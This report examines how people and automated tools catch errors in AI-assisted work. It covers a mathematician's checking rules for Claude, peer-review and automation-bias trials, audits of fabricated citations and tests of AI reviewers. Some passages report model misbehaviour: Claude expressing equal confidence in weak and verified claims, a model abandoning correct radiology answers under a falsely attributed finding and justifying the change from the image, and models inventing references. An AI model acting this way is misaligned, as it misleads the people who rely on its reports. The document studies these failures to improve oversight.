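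Zeilberger's note covers only the Chomp challenge. Another of the five results is the value of a very large "Geode number" in five dimensions. Amdeberhan, Kauers and Zeilberger (2025) had offered a donation for the four-dimensional value and reported that Dean Rubine's computer took 35.9 hours to find it. Padhi reports that the new method reproduced Rubine's value in under three minutes. This is a good external check on the method, but the five-dimensional value needs separate confirmation.

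A long proof is harder to check than a number. In *Counting Standard Young Tableaux With Restricted Runs*, Kauers and Zeilberger (2020) offered $200 for the first proof of each of four conjectures. Padhi claims to have proved two of them with Claude, but a specialist would have to read the argument step by step to confirm it. The account of how the work went, including what Claude could and couldn't do, is also Padhi's own.

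### Padhi's checking rules

Padhi adopted each rule after an error that it would have prevented. The main rule is to run an external check on a result before building on it. In one problem, Claude had simplified a counting formula in five successive steps, and each step agreed with the one before. This showed that the steps were consistent, but it could not reveal a mistake they all shared. A script of about twenty lines then compared the final formula with five values already known by other means and two that had played no part in the derivation, and all seven matched.

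Another rule is to try every new tool on a solved problem first. This exposed a routine in a mathematics library that failed on the library's own documented examples. Without the trial, Padhi might have blamed the mathematics. The practice also revealed a sign error that had spoiled two days of output.

When a search finds nothing, the range of formulas searched may be too small, or the whole approach may be wrong. Widening the search helps only in the first case. To distinguish the two, Padhi had the programs count the candidate formulas before comparing them with the data. If there were none, the range was too small, and if there were some but all of them failed, the formulation was wrong. Before adding this count, Padhi had wasted considerable effort widening searches that could never have succeeded.

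Negative controls guard against success for the wrong reason. For a problem about counting permutations (orderings of a list), the formula included a correction for certain positions. Padhi and Claude also ran a version without the correction, and as expected, it failed exactly where the correction applies. If that version had given the right totals everywhere, the full formula's success would not have been evidence that the correction was right.

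Claude also tended to respond to an obstacle by proposing a new approach that contained the same obstacle in different notation, and these loops could take hours. Padhi ended them by asking Claude what result would refute each new proposal and having it keep a record of the approaches already ruled out. When Claude couldn't name such a result, the proposal was nearly always an old one restated.

The paper also labels how well each claim is supported. "Proved" means there is a complete argument, "machine-verified" means a computer has confirmed an identity exactly over a stated range, and "supported" means that a pattern fits the data so far. The distinction proved its worth in Chomp. Take a position with three full rows of b squares above a tail of q single squares. For b from 2 to 6, the player to move loses when q is 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which fits the formula

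q = 2b − 3

For b = 7 the formula gives 11, but the correct value is 12. A similar formula for four full rows was also correct in five cases and wrong in the sixth.

### What Claude did not supply

Padhi names three things that had to come from outside the model, one of which was an estimate of how long a computation would take. Claude regularly proposed computations without considering running time, and its estimates were unreliable when Padhi asked for them. In one computation that needed six coefficients, the program was set to calculate twelve and never finished. Padhi instead estimated running time by timing a small case and extrapolating.

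Claude also tended to keep going, so Padhi had to decide when an approach was exhausted or a result was complete. This tendency may depend on how people use a model. In the AdaBoost project, Claude readily recommended changing direction in a fresh conversation.

The third was calibration, meaning confidence that matches the strength of the evidence. Claude sounded equally confident about a pattern that had held five times and an identity it had verified symbolically, so a reader couldn't have told from the wording which claim was likely to fail.

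According to Padhi, every error in the paper's published list was found by comparison with an independently known quantity, and none by reading. That fits what happened with the planted defects. It is also what one would expect from a reader who couldn't follow much of the mathematics. A specialist might have found some of those errors by reading.

Padhi believes Claude working unsupervised would have produced "a confident and substantially incorrect document". The errors make this plausible, but there was no unsupervised run for comparison. The Bolzano system, which has a built-in checking agent, needed little or no steering for several proofs, so it may be possible to automate some of what Padhi did by hand.

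### When checking can stand in for domain knowledge

The two cases are only weak evidence that disciplined checking matters more than knowing the subject. Four of the six experts who trained a model missed the leakage, while Padhi, a novice in combinatorics, caught one error after another. But Padhi had about two months and the participants had half an hour, and nobody has tested the same people both with and without the rules.

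Padhi also wasn't a novice at computing. Zeilberger's note calls him a "computer whiz", and most of the checks were programs that he had to run and interpret. Someone who knew neither mathematics nor computing might have accepted a search that found nothing as proof that no solution existed.

Specialists had also already written down much of the subject's domain knowledge. They had stated the problems exactly and published tables of winning bites, the first terms of sequences and a 6,036-digit number that took a day and a half to compute. Padhi could check Claude's output against these values without knowing why they were right. More knowledge would probably have saved time, as problem-specific guidance did on MERLIN-BENCH.

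In the employee data, by contrast, no one could look up who had left, so even a patient participant couldn't have checked the predictions against correct answers. A negative control could still have exposed the leakage. A participant could have told the agent to label everyone who spends more than six hours a week on email as having left, and then to retrain the program. The program would have predicted this arbitrary label almost perfectly too, which would have shown that its accuracy wasn't evidence about who leaves.

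That test takes a few minutes and very little statistics, but someone has to suspect the accuracy before running it. The two participants who recognised the leakage problem were both data scientists. Domain knowledge helps most in raising that suspicion, because a person who has it knows which result looks too good and what to compare it with. In the bracket note, anyone can look up a fatigue strength, but a designer who has never heard that aluminium differs from steel has no reason to.

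## How often people notice a model's mistakes

Padhi's list of corrected errors can't give a detection rate because it leaves out errors nobody found. Measuring that rate requires a text whose errors are known beforehand.

A team can estimate how many errors its own reviewers miss by planting some. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a long report, and the reviewer finds 12 of them plus 9 real errors that nobody knew about. The detection rate for the planted errors is 60%. If the rate is the same for real errors, the report contained about 9 / 0.6 = 15 of them, and about 6 remain. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, for example because the editor altered numbers but never removed a caveat.

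### Peer reviewers without AI

Long before language models existed, medical journals tested how well specialists find errors in technical text written by people. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, or about 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

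The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group didn't know it was in a study, and its results weren't notably different either, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low rate.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or roughly 30%.

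The reviewers in this trial weren't rushing, since those who had received training spent an average of 117 minutes on each review and those who hadn't spent 109, according to the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The trained groups found more major errors than the control group at first, but the advantage had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes changes in scientific publishing. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

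Some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often caught a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Mismatches between results and conclusions can be harder to notice. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment with a fictitious manuscript in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

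A second or third reviewer adds less when some errors are much harder to notice than others. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers would find 66% of the errors (1 − 0.7³). If half the errors instead had a 55% chance of detection and the other half only 5%, each reviewer would still average 30%, but three together would find only about 53%. About 90% of the errors they missed would be the hard ones.

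The trials probably understate what reviewers noticed, because they count only what people wrote down. A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may not list the others. The averages also leave out false alarms, so they can't show what share of the errors a reviewer reported were real. Even so, a specialist who reads a technical paper for two hours and reports a third of its major errors is doing about as well as these reviewers did.

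### Two kinds of automation bias

Mistakes in a model's draft can also be hard to notice because readers may expect the system to be right. Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Bengio and colleagues report that people made both kinds of error in aviation and in monitoring tasks with automated systems that did not use AI.

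A designer who accepts the steel rule in the bracket note makes the first kind of error, and one who forgets the bolt holes because the note doesn't mention them makes the second. Here "omission" refers to the designer's lapse, although something missing from the note caused it.

Some of this bias may be a tendency to follow advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice given to clinicians, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it had, so removing the model's name from a draft would not necessarily make reviewers more careful.

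### Wrong suggestions in radiology and pathology

The most striking evidence of commission errors comes from mammography. Roy and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

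| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between accuracy with right and wrong suggestions doesn't measure how much wrong suggestions hurt compared with working alone, because right suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. Radiologists could accept or reject a rating but couldn't ask for reasons, and the task didn't involve reading text.

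*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system's real mistakes instead of invented ones. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with the system's estimate on screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing.

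The AI helped on average, reducing the typical error from about 14 percentage points to about 12. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), someone who had been on the right side of the threshold without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI moved someone from the wrong side to the right one.

To see how much people relied on the AI, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far each final estimate had moved:

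reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the AI's estimate, and 1 means they adopted it. The average was 0.51, about halfway. If the true figure is 22%, the pathologist's estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, splitting the difference gives 30%, which seems reasonable but puts the sample on the wrong side of 25%.

Reliance fell with experience, by about 0.18 from the least to the most experienced group, although only two participants had less than five years of experience. It rose with participants' confidence in their AI-assisted estimates. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between estimates made two weeks apart.

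The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is not directly comparable with the mammography results. Measured the same way, the wrong suggestions would have caused errors in about 18% of the inexperienced radiologists' ratings and about 11% of the very experienced ones' (30% of cases multiplied by the drop in each row of the table). Someone reviewing a model's draft needs to know how often people accept a claim when it is wrong, because a low share of harmful decisions overall may only mean that the system was usually right.

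### Experts doing their own work

Experts may resist bad AI advice better in their own jobs than in many laboratory experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI systems that support people's decisions. Nine found automation bias and four did not. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers with no stake in what they judged, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited people with domain knowledge but gave them tasks unlike their real work.

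Three studies in which experts did a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four studies that found no evidence of it also gave experts realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is plausible, since online workers paid by the task earn more by agreeing quickly.

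The comparison is fragile, however, because it rests on about a dozen studies that differed in many other ways. The groups of studies that found bias also add up to ten instead of nine. The mammography experiment doesn't fit the pattern either, since radiologists routinely rate mammograms in their work.

Realistic work with something at stake may reduce automation bias, but skilled people doing that work can still lose accuracy. Roy and colleagues cite evidence of this from older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In a population-scale study by Fenton and colleagues, the chance that a reader would rank a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without cancer was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. In another study, by Povyakalo and colleagues, the software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered the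 share found by the six best readers by 14.5 points.

### What makes errors easier or harder to notice

A reader who can't verify everything looks for signs of carelessness, such as a muddled sentence or a unit that changes halfway down the page. These signs often accompany errors of content in drafts written by people. A model produces smooth text whether or not the content is right, so the reader loses that warning. The medical experiments didn't vary fluency, so they can't show how large this effect is.

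There is better evidence that people check less when they like a result. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Those who read the positive version detected fewer errors and gave the identical methods higher scores. An expert who has steered a model toward a favourite idea is in a similar position when the draft supports it.

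A model's explanation may not reveal the error either. Roy and colleagues let AI agents answer questions about radiology images and then gave them a false finding. When the researchers attributed the finding to a radiologist, Claude Opus 5 abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases, compared with 1 of 13 when the finding came from an image-analysis tool. In one case, it first described a normally curved diaphragm, then reported that the curve was gone and cited the image as evidence. Someone who read only the second explanation would not have known that the model had changed its answer. The test was small, and the two conditions differed in more than the source, but it shows why a model's detailed justification isn't an external check on its answer.

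Time pressure made the errors in the pathology experiment larger but not more frequent. Participants had only ten seconds for half of the images. The AI led them across the threshold in 19 of 280 estimates with the time limit and the same number without it. In those cases, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without. Average reliance on the AI also rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the limit. The number of cases is small, and a countdown isn't much like a deadline. More time doesn't guarantee good results either, since the *BMJ* reviewers took nearly two hours and still missed most of the major errors.

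Forming a view before seeing the model's answer can help people notice its mistakes. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation first. Those who formed a hypothesis and then used the AI to test it tended to use it more appropriately and decide more accurately. This method is especially useful for catching omissions, because the draft contains nothing to question. The designer could spend five minutes listing what a fatigue note should cover before opening the draft. If the list includes "holes, welds and threads", the missing paragraph about the bolt holes is easy to notice.

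In a randomised experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Skipping a check isn't always a bias, though. If p is the chance that a claim is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss the check would prevent and c its cost, the check is worth making when

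p × d × L > c

Suppose that looking up a value takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of errors, and that each error caught prevents 20 hours of rework. The check saves time on average if the chance of an error is above about 0.9%. If models improve until only 1 value in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who cares only about time should stop looking values up, and the remaining errors will go unnoticed. Where a wrong value could injure someone, the loss from an error is so large that the check is still worthwhile.

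A reviewer who already has the answer can check a draft against it quickly, but sometimes the only way to check a result is to redo the work. The draft then saves little time, and the reviewer has a strong incentive to trust it. Other checks take seconds, but someone has to think of them. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) studied discrepancies, meaning statements that can't all be true. In a group of 200 patients, for example, each patient is 0.5% of the total, so no subgroup can be 18.1%. Readers can spot this without medical knowledge if they are in the habit of doing the division.

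How often people notice mistakes can also change as they get used to a system. Bengio and colleagues report that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so a run of good drafts could make a reviewer less careful with the next one. In one clinical study they cite, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after AI support was introduced. One proposed countermeasure is a "reliance drill", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its employees trust a system too much. It could do this by planting errors in a draft, which would also let it measure how often its own reviewers notice mistakes.

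### From diagnosis to technical text

The rates from radiology and pathology don't predict the rates for document review. A radiologist judges one image with the main evidence in view and can form an independent opinion fairly quickly. A technical report may contain hundreds of claims whose evidence is in other documents, which should make errors harder to catch. On the other hand, the bracket note shows that it relies on an endurance limit, which a specialist can challenge, while a bare rating gives no reasoning to criticise.

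The peer-review trials used the right kind of text, but people had written it, and the reviewers had no part in producing it. An expert who has spent an hour steering a draft is less independent than those reviewers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted their opinions toward the ones it suggested. An expert's opinion may likewise have shifted before checking begins, which is another reason to write down an expected answer first or give the draft to a colleague who hasn't seen the conversation.

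Ma and colleagues set a hiring task that is closer to expert-in-the-loop writing. None of the participants whose notebooks contained leakage noticed it, including the experts. A fabricated reference is a simpler test of whether anyone checks, because looking it up usually takes only a minute and requires little knowledge of the subject.

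## Fabricated references that passed review

A cited work either exists or doesn't, so researchers can check millions of references for fabrications by computer. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls fabricated references the most measurable case of a problem that probably affects all knowledge work. If a fabricated reference reaches print, the author, any co-authors and the reviewers either didn't look it up or didn't notice that it was fabricated.

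Unlike a fabricated reference, one with an ordinary mistake, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number, can still lead a reader to the work. Ordinary mistakes are also far more common, which makes fabrications hard to count. In an audit of research on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated.

### How a model invents a reference

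A model writes a reference one word at a time, like any other text. If the designer of the aluminium bracket asks for a source on fatigue in 6061, the model produces a plausible surname, a title containing "fatigue" and "6061", a suitable journal, a volume and a year. Each piece is probable given the ones before it, but the pieces may not all belong to the same paper. The most probable continuation may well be the real reference if the paper is famous, because the training text repeats it often, but for an obscure paper the model may have learned little more than what such references look like.

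*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that post-training can make this worse if it penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident answers. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied, depending on the model and the date.

Those rates apply when someone asks for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any. Asking a model to add citations to a finished paragraph is riskier than asking it to explain something, because the model has to supply a reference that fits a claim already written.

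Fabricated references can look convincing. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In 66, everything seemed to be invented. Another 27 mixed real and invented details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Four mainly relied on a valid identifier that led to a different paper, so a reader who clicked the link would see a real article and might stop checking. Two were unfinished templates, one of which named its author as "Firstname Lastname". The last had a plausible title and what may have been a real researcher's name.

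The coding procedure gave every reference a second category, which guaranteed the result Ansari stresses, that every reference combined at least two kinds of failure. Still, a reference can be false even when its title suits the subject, its author names are familiar and its link works, so a reader has to compare all the details with a single real record.

Fabricated references often list well-known researchers. When Zhao and colleagues could match the listed authors to real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than authors listed on comparable real references. A model is more likely to produce a well-known name than an obscure one, and a well-known name also makes readers less suspicious.

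### What the audits counted

GPTZero, a company that sells software for checking citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and its staff confirmed the flagged references by hand. They excluded errors a person could plausibly have made, such as misspellings and dead links, according to The Indian Express' *How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research* (2026). The company found the 100 references that Ansari classified in 53 papers. Its page also gives the number of papers as 51, and news reports repeated that figure. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. GPTZero used the result to promote its product, as The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out, but it also published the list, so anyone can look up the references.

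*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three language technology conferences. Software flagged 2,950 papers citing titles it couldn't match to a database. When the researchers checked these papers by hand, only 295 (10%) contained a fabricated reference. The number of such papers rose from 20 of 7,236 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 of 10,606 in 2025 (2.59%). The researchers stopped checking a paper once they had found one fabrication, so they can't say how many fabricated references there were in total.

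The largest audit of individual references appeared in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the details in the citing paper. If the two didn't match, the software searched for the title in four databases, including Google Scholar, and classified the reference as fabricated if none of them contained it. The software's precision was 91%, which suggests that about 360 of the 4,046 references it classified as fabricated were false alarms.

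In October 2026, the same team published an audit of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) summarises the audit. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

| Audit | Papers affected | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 53 of 4,841 (1.1%) | 100, total not reported |
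| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | 295 of 17,842 (1.7%) | At least 295 of 741,656 (0.04%) |
| Biomedicine, January 2023 to February 2026 | 2,810 of 2,471,758 (0.11%) | 4,046 of 97.1 million (0.004%) |
| Science, engineering and computing, January 2023 to March 2026 | 619 of 500,000 (0.12%) | 1,135 of 21.6 million (0.005%) |

If NeurIPS papers cite about 42 works each, as papers at the ACL conferences do, roughly 0.05% of their references were fabricated.

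The biomedical averages cover a period in which the rate rose steeply. About 1 paper in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with 1 in 277 (36 per 10,000) in the first seven weeks of 2026. News reports often give the increase as from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers, but those figures count fabricated references, and some papers contain several. The audit checked about 39 references per paper on average, so even at the highest rate, only about 1 reference in 6,900 was fabricated.

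Most affected papers contain one or two fabricated references among many real ones, so spot checks can easily miss them. If one reference in a list of 40 is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up 5 at random has a 12.5% chance of picking it.

### A much higher estimate

Zhao and colleagues estimated the share of references that were fabricated, without deciding which individual references were false. They tried to match the titles of 111 million references, from 2.5 million papers in four repositories, to scholarly databases. Some titles had always failed to match because of formatting errors or missing database entries. They therefore used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline and attributed the later increase to hallucination. For example, if 1.5% of titles failed to match before and 1.8% do now, the estimate is that 0.3% of references are hallucinated.

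By August 2025, the estimated share of references that were hallucinated had reached 0.39% on arXiv, which hosts preprints (papers posted before peer review) in physics, mathematics and computing. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, a similar repository for biology, 0.27% in PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. If the trends continued to December, the four repositories gained an estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

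The estimate for PubMed Central is about 20 times the rate in the *Lancet* audit, which works out at 0.013% of references at the end of 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team checked. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so fabrications are probably more common among the excluded references. The team also didn't measure how many fabrications its software missed. Zhao's method could overcount, because it would treat anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 as hallucination.

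Estimates for computing conferences differ too. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites Russinovich and colleagues, who found at least two likely hallucinated references in about 1 in 20 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences. GPTZero found at least one such reference in about 1 in 91 NeurIPS papers. The two teams may have used different standards of proof, so neither figure should be taken as the exact rate.

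### Counting only the survivors

Audits of published papers can't give a detection rate, because they count only the fabricated references that nobody removed. If authors had submitted 105 fabricated references to NeurIPS and 100 had passed review, the reviewers would have caught about 5%. If authors had submitted 1,000, the reviewers would have caught 90%, and GPTZero would have found the same 100. Ansari writes that reviewers caught none of the 100, but this is true of any list of references that passed review. Audits also miss fabricated references that authors removed before submission.

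Zhao and colleagues partly get around this problem by comparing papers before and after moderation. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and estimated that 78.8% of non-existent citations still passed moderation. The other 21% or so stayed off the site, but moderators may not have noticed them. Moderators don't systematically check references, and the rejected manuscripts probably had other faults.

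The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published journal versions. Of the hallucinated references in the preprints, 85.3% remained in the published versions. The 14.7% that were removed are the closest these audits come to a detection rate, but that figure combines the work of authors, reviewers and copy-editors. It may also include false references that disappeared because an author deleted a paragraph for another reason. It excludes any papers that journals rejected because of their references, since those had no published version to compare.

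Comparing preprints with journal articles in general is less informative. Topaz's team found 37.2 fabricated references per 10,000 preprints on medRxiv, a medical repository, and 16.4 per 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. Peer review may have removed some fabricated references, but these were different papers by different authors, so the rates may have differed before review.

### Language models and paper mills

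The timing of the rise suggests that language models caused it. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, biomedical papers often take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and the rate in the *Lancet* audit climbed from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues also found more hallucinated references in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44).

But these audits can't establish what caused the trend. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as another possible contributor. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers from 2025, which covered subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria and together contained 15 fabricated references. Paper mills can use language models too, so the two explanations overlap, but a mill's false references reveal little about how well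 an honest expert checks a draft. Changes in which journals the archive includes could also have affected the trend.

An author can also copy a false reference without using a model. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a non-existent paper, which other papers had cited. In at least one of the NeurIPS cases, the same invented reference had already appeared in an early version of someone else's preprint. A model may have learned it from there, or an author may have copied it. Either way, a search for the title would have seemed to confirm that the paper existed.

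### An author who had checked

Topaz began the *Lancet* audit after missing a fabricated reference himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that models hallucinate and had deliberately checked every reference, he told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned one reference, and it turned out not to exist. It had already passed several layers of review, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. Topaz said he was "mortified", having studied AI for 15 years.

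Neither account makes clear whether the chatbot added the reference before or after Topaz checked the list. If the reference was already there, he accepted a false reference. If the chatbot added it later, his check may have been sound. Authors can guard against the second possibility by checking the references again after the model's last edit, even if they asked it only to improve the wording.

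Naito cites *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which a lawyer filed a document citing precedents that didn't exist and the trial court relied on them in its order. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order on 30 June 2025. Both the lawyer and the trial court had the expertise to assess the legal argument, but a search for the case names would have been enough to expose the problem.

### Whether other errors got through too

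People who miss a false reference may also miss errors in the data or the argument, since someone who skipped such an easy check may have skipped harder ones. In the Georgia case, the false precedents were part of the court's reasoning, so the argument itself was flawed. A false reference in a machine-learning paper may support only a passing remark about earlier work, and the paper's experiments can still be sound.

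Reviewers may also do more good by spending their time on the experiments than on the references. If 1 NeurIPS paper in 91 contains fabricated references and each paper has about 42 references, a reviewer who spends a minute on each reference will need about 64 hours, on average, to find one affected paper. An author checking at the same pace will find a false reference about every five minutes if a model supplied the references and invented one in five, which is near the lowest rate in the experiments Zhao and colleagues cite. A fabricated reference in print is therefore stronger evidence of careless checking by the author than by the reviewers.

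There is some evidence that false references and other faults go together. Manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had 4.5 times the rate of hallucinated references in accepted ones. Rates were also higher in papers by one author or a small team than in papers by larger teams. Extra co-authors may catch mistakes, or larger teams may rely less on models for references. The NeurIPS audit didn't test whether the papers' findings were correct. Researchers could measure the connection directly by planting false references and methodological errors in the same manuscripts and checking whether reviewers who miss one kind also miss the other.

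Even if every work in a reference list exists, the works may not support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real source for a claim it doesn't make is more common than inventing a source, and harder to detect. For example, the bracket note could cite a real engineering handbook for the rule that the endurance limit is half the tensile strength. The handbook would be easy to find, and the rule might be on the cited page, but in a chapter about steel.

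## What automated checks catch and miss

Software can look up references far faster than people can, which is how the audits found fabrications that authors and reviewers had missed. A second model can also review the draft, and software can test a calculation or proof. Each check compares the draft with something different, so each would find different faults in the bracket note.

| Check | Compares the draft with | Could find | Would miss |
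|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | A database of published works | A handbook that doesn't exist | A real handbook cited for a rule about steel |
| Another model's reading | The rest of the draft and what the model learned in training | The steel rule, if the model knows it doesn't apply to aluminium | A mistake the model shares |
| Numerical or formal verification | The rules of arithmetic or logic | A slip in a calculation | A false premise, such as an endurance limit for aluminium |

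### Looking up references

Citation-checking software flags a reference if it can't find a matching record, so a plausible title doesn't help a fabricated reference pass, though it might fool a human reader. Flagging every failed match causes many false alarms, however. In the audit of language technology conferences, which used this approach, only 10% of the flagged papers contained a fabricated reference.

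An author with 40 references can check every flag within minutes, so low precision does little harm before submission. But if a conference automatically rejected papers based on flags with 10% precision, most of the authors it punished would have done nothing wrong.

Software can check whether a real source supports a claim only by opening the source. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and ran twelve reviewing systems on them. Some of the errors misquoted a number from a cited paper or reversed its conclusion, which a title search can't reveal. The team's own system, Skepthical, always retrieves the cited papers for the claims it checks. In astrophysics, it found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. One of the other systems,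 the coding agent Claude Code, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did.

In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors, while three other systems, including two models with no access to the cited papers, found 58 to 60%. The researchers think that field's literature is covered well enough in training data for models to judge many citations without looking them up. If so, retrieval matters most for sources that training data covers poorly, such as a company's internal test reports. Retrieval also helps only with claims the software selects for checking, and Skepthical's citation module missed errors mainly because it had not selected the claims.

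### Tests with planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. Models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made it harder by also deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Together, the systems found 93.

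The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plan in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and published only the favourable ones. A careful reviewer would have asked about this.

Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and edited documents. A file-comparison program does this perfectly, but it needs the original. For a new draft, which has no original, a program can instead search for each item on a list of what the draft should cover.

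Litvak checked only some of the 100 planted errors by hand, and a model judged which errors the systems had found. Reviewer3 may also have scored low partly because it is designed to report only a few high-priority problems per paper.

Other tests produced similar results. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight subjects, and the best system found 71.6% of them. It found 85% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. In Zubeldia's test, the best systems found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. These rates are well above the 30% or so of major errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found, but the papers and errors were different, so the comparison doesn't show that models review better than people.

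The results also depend heavily on the prompt. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it read each astrophysics paper, ran no code and found 28.8% of the errors. With detailed instructions on what to check and how, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the papers and found 61.0%, including 91.1% of the numerical errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models. They found 12.1% of planted errors when asked for a review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's claims. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received. An author who wants numbers checked should therefore ask for that explicitly and make sure the model runs the calculations.

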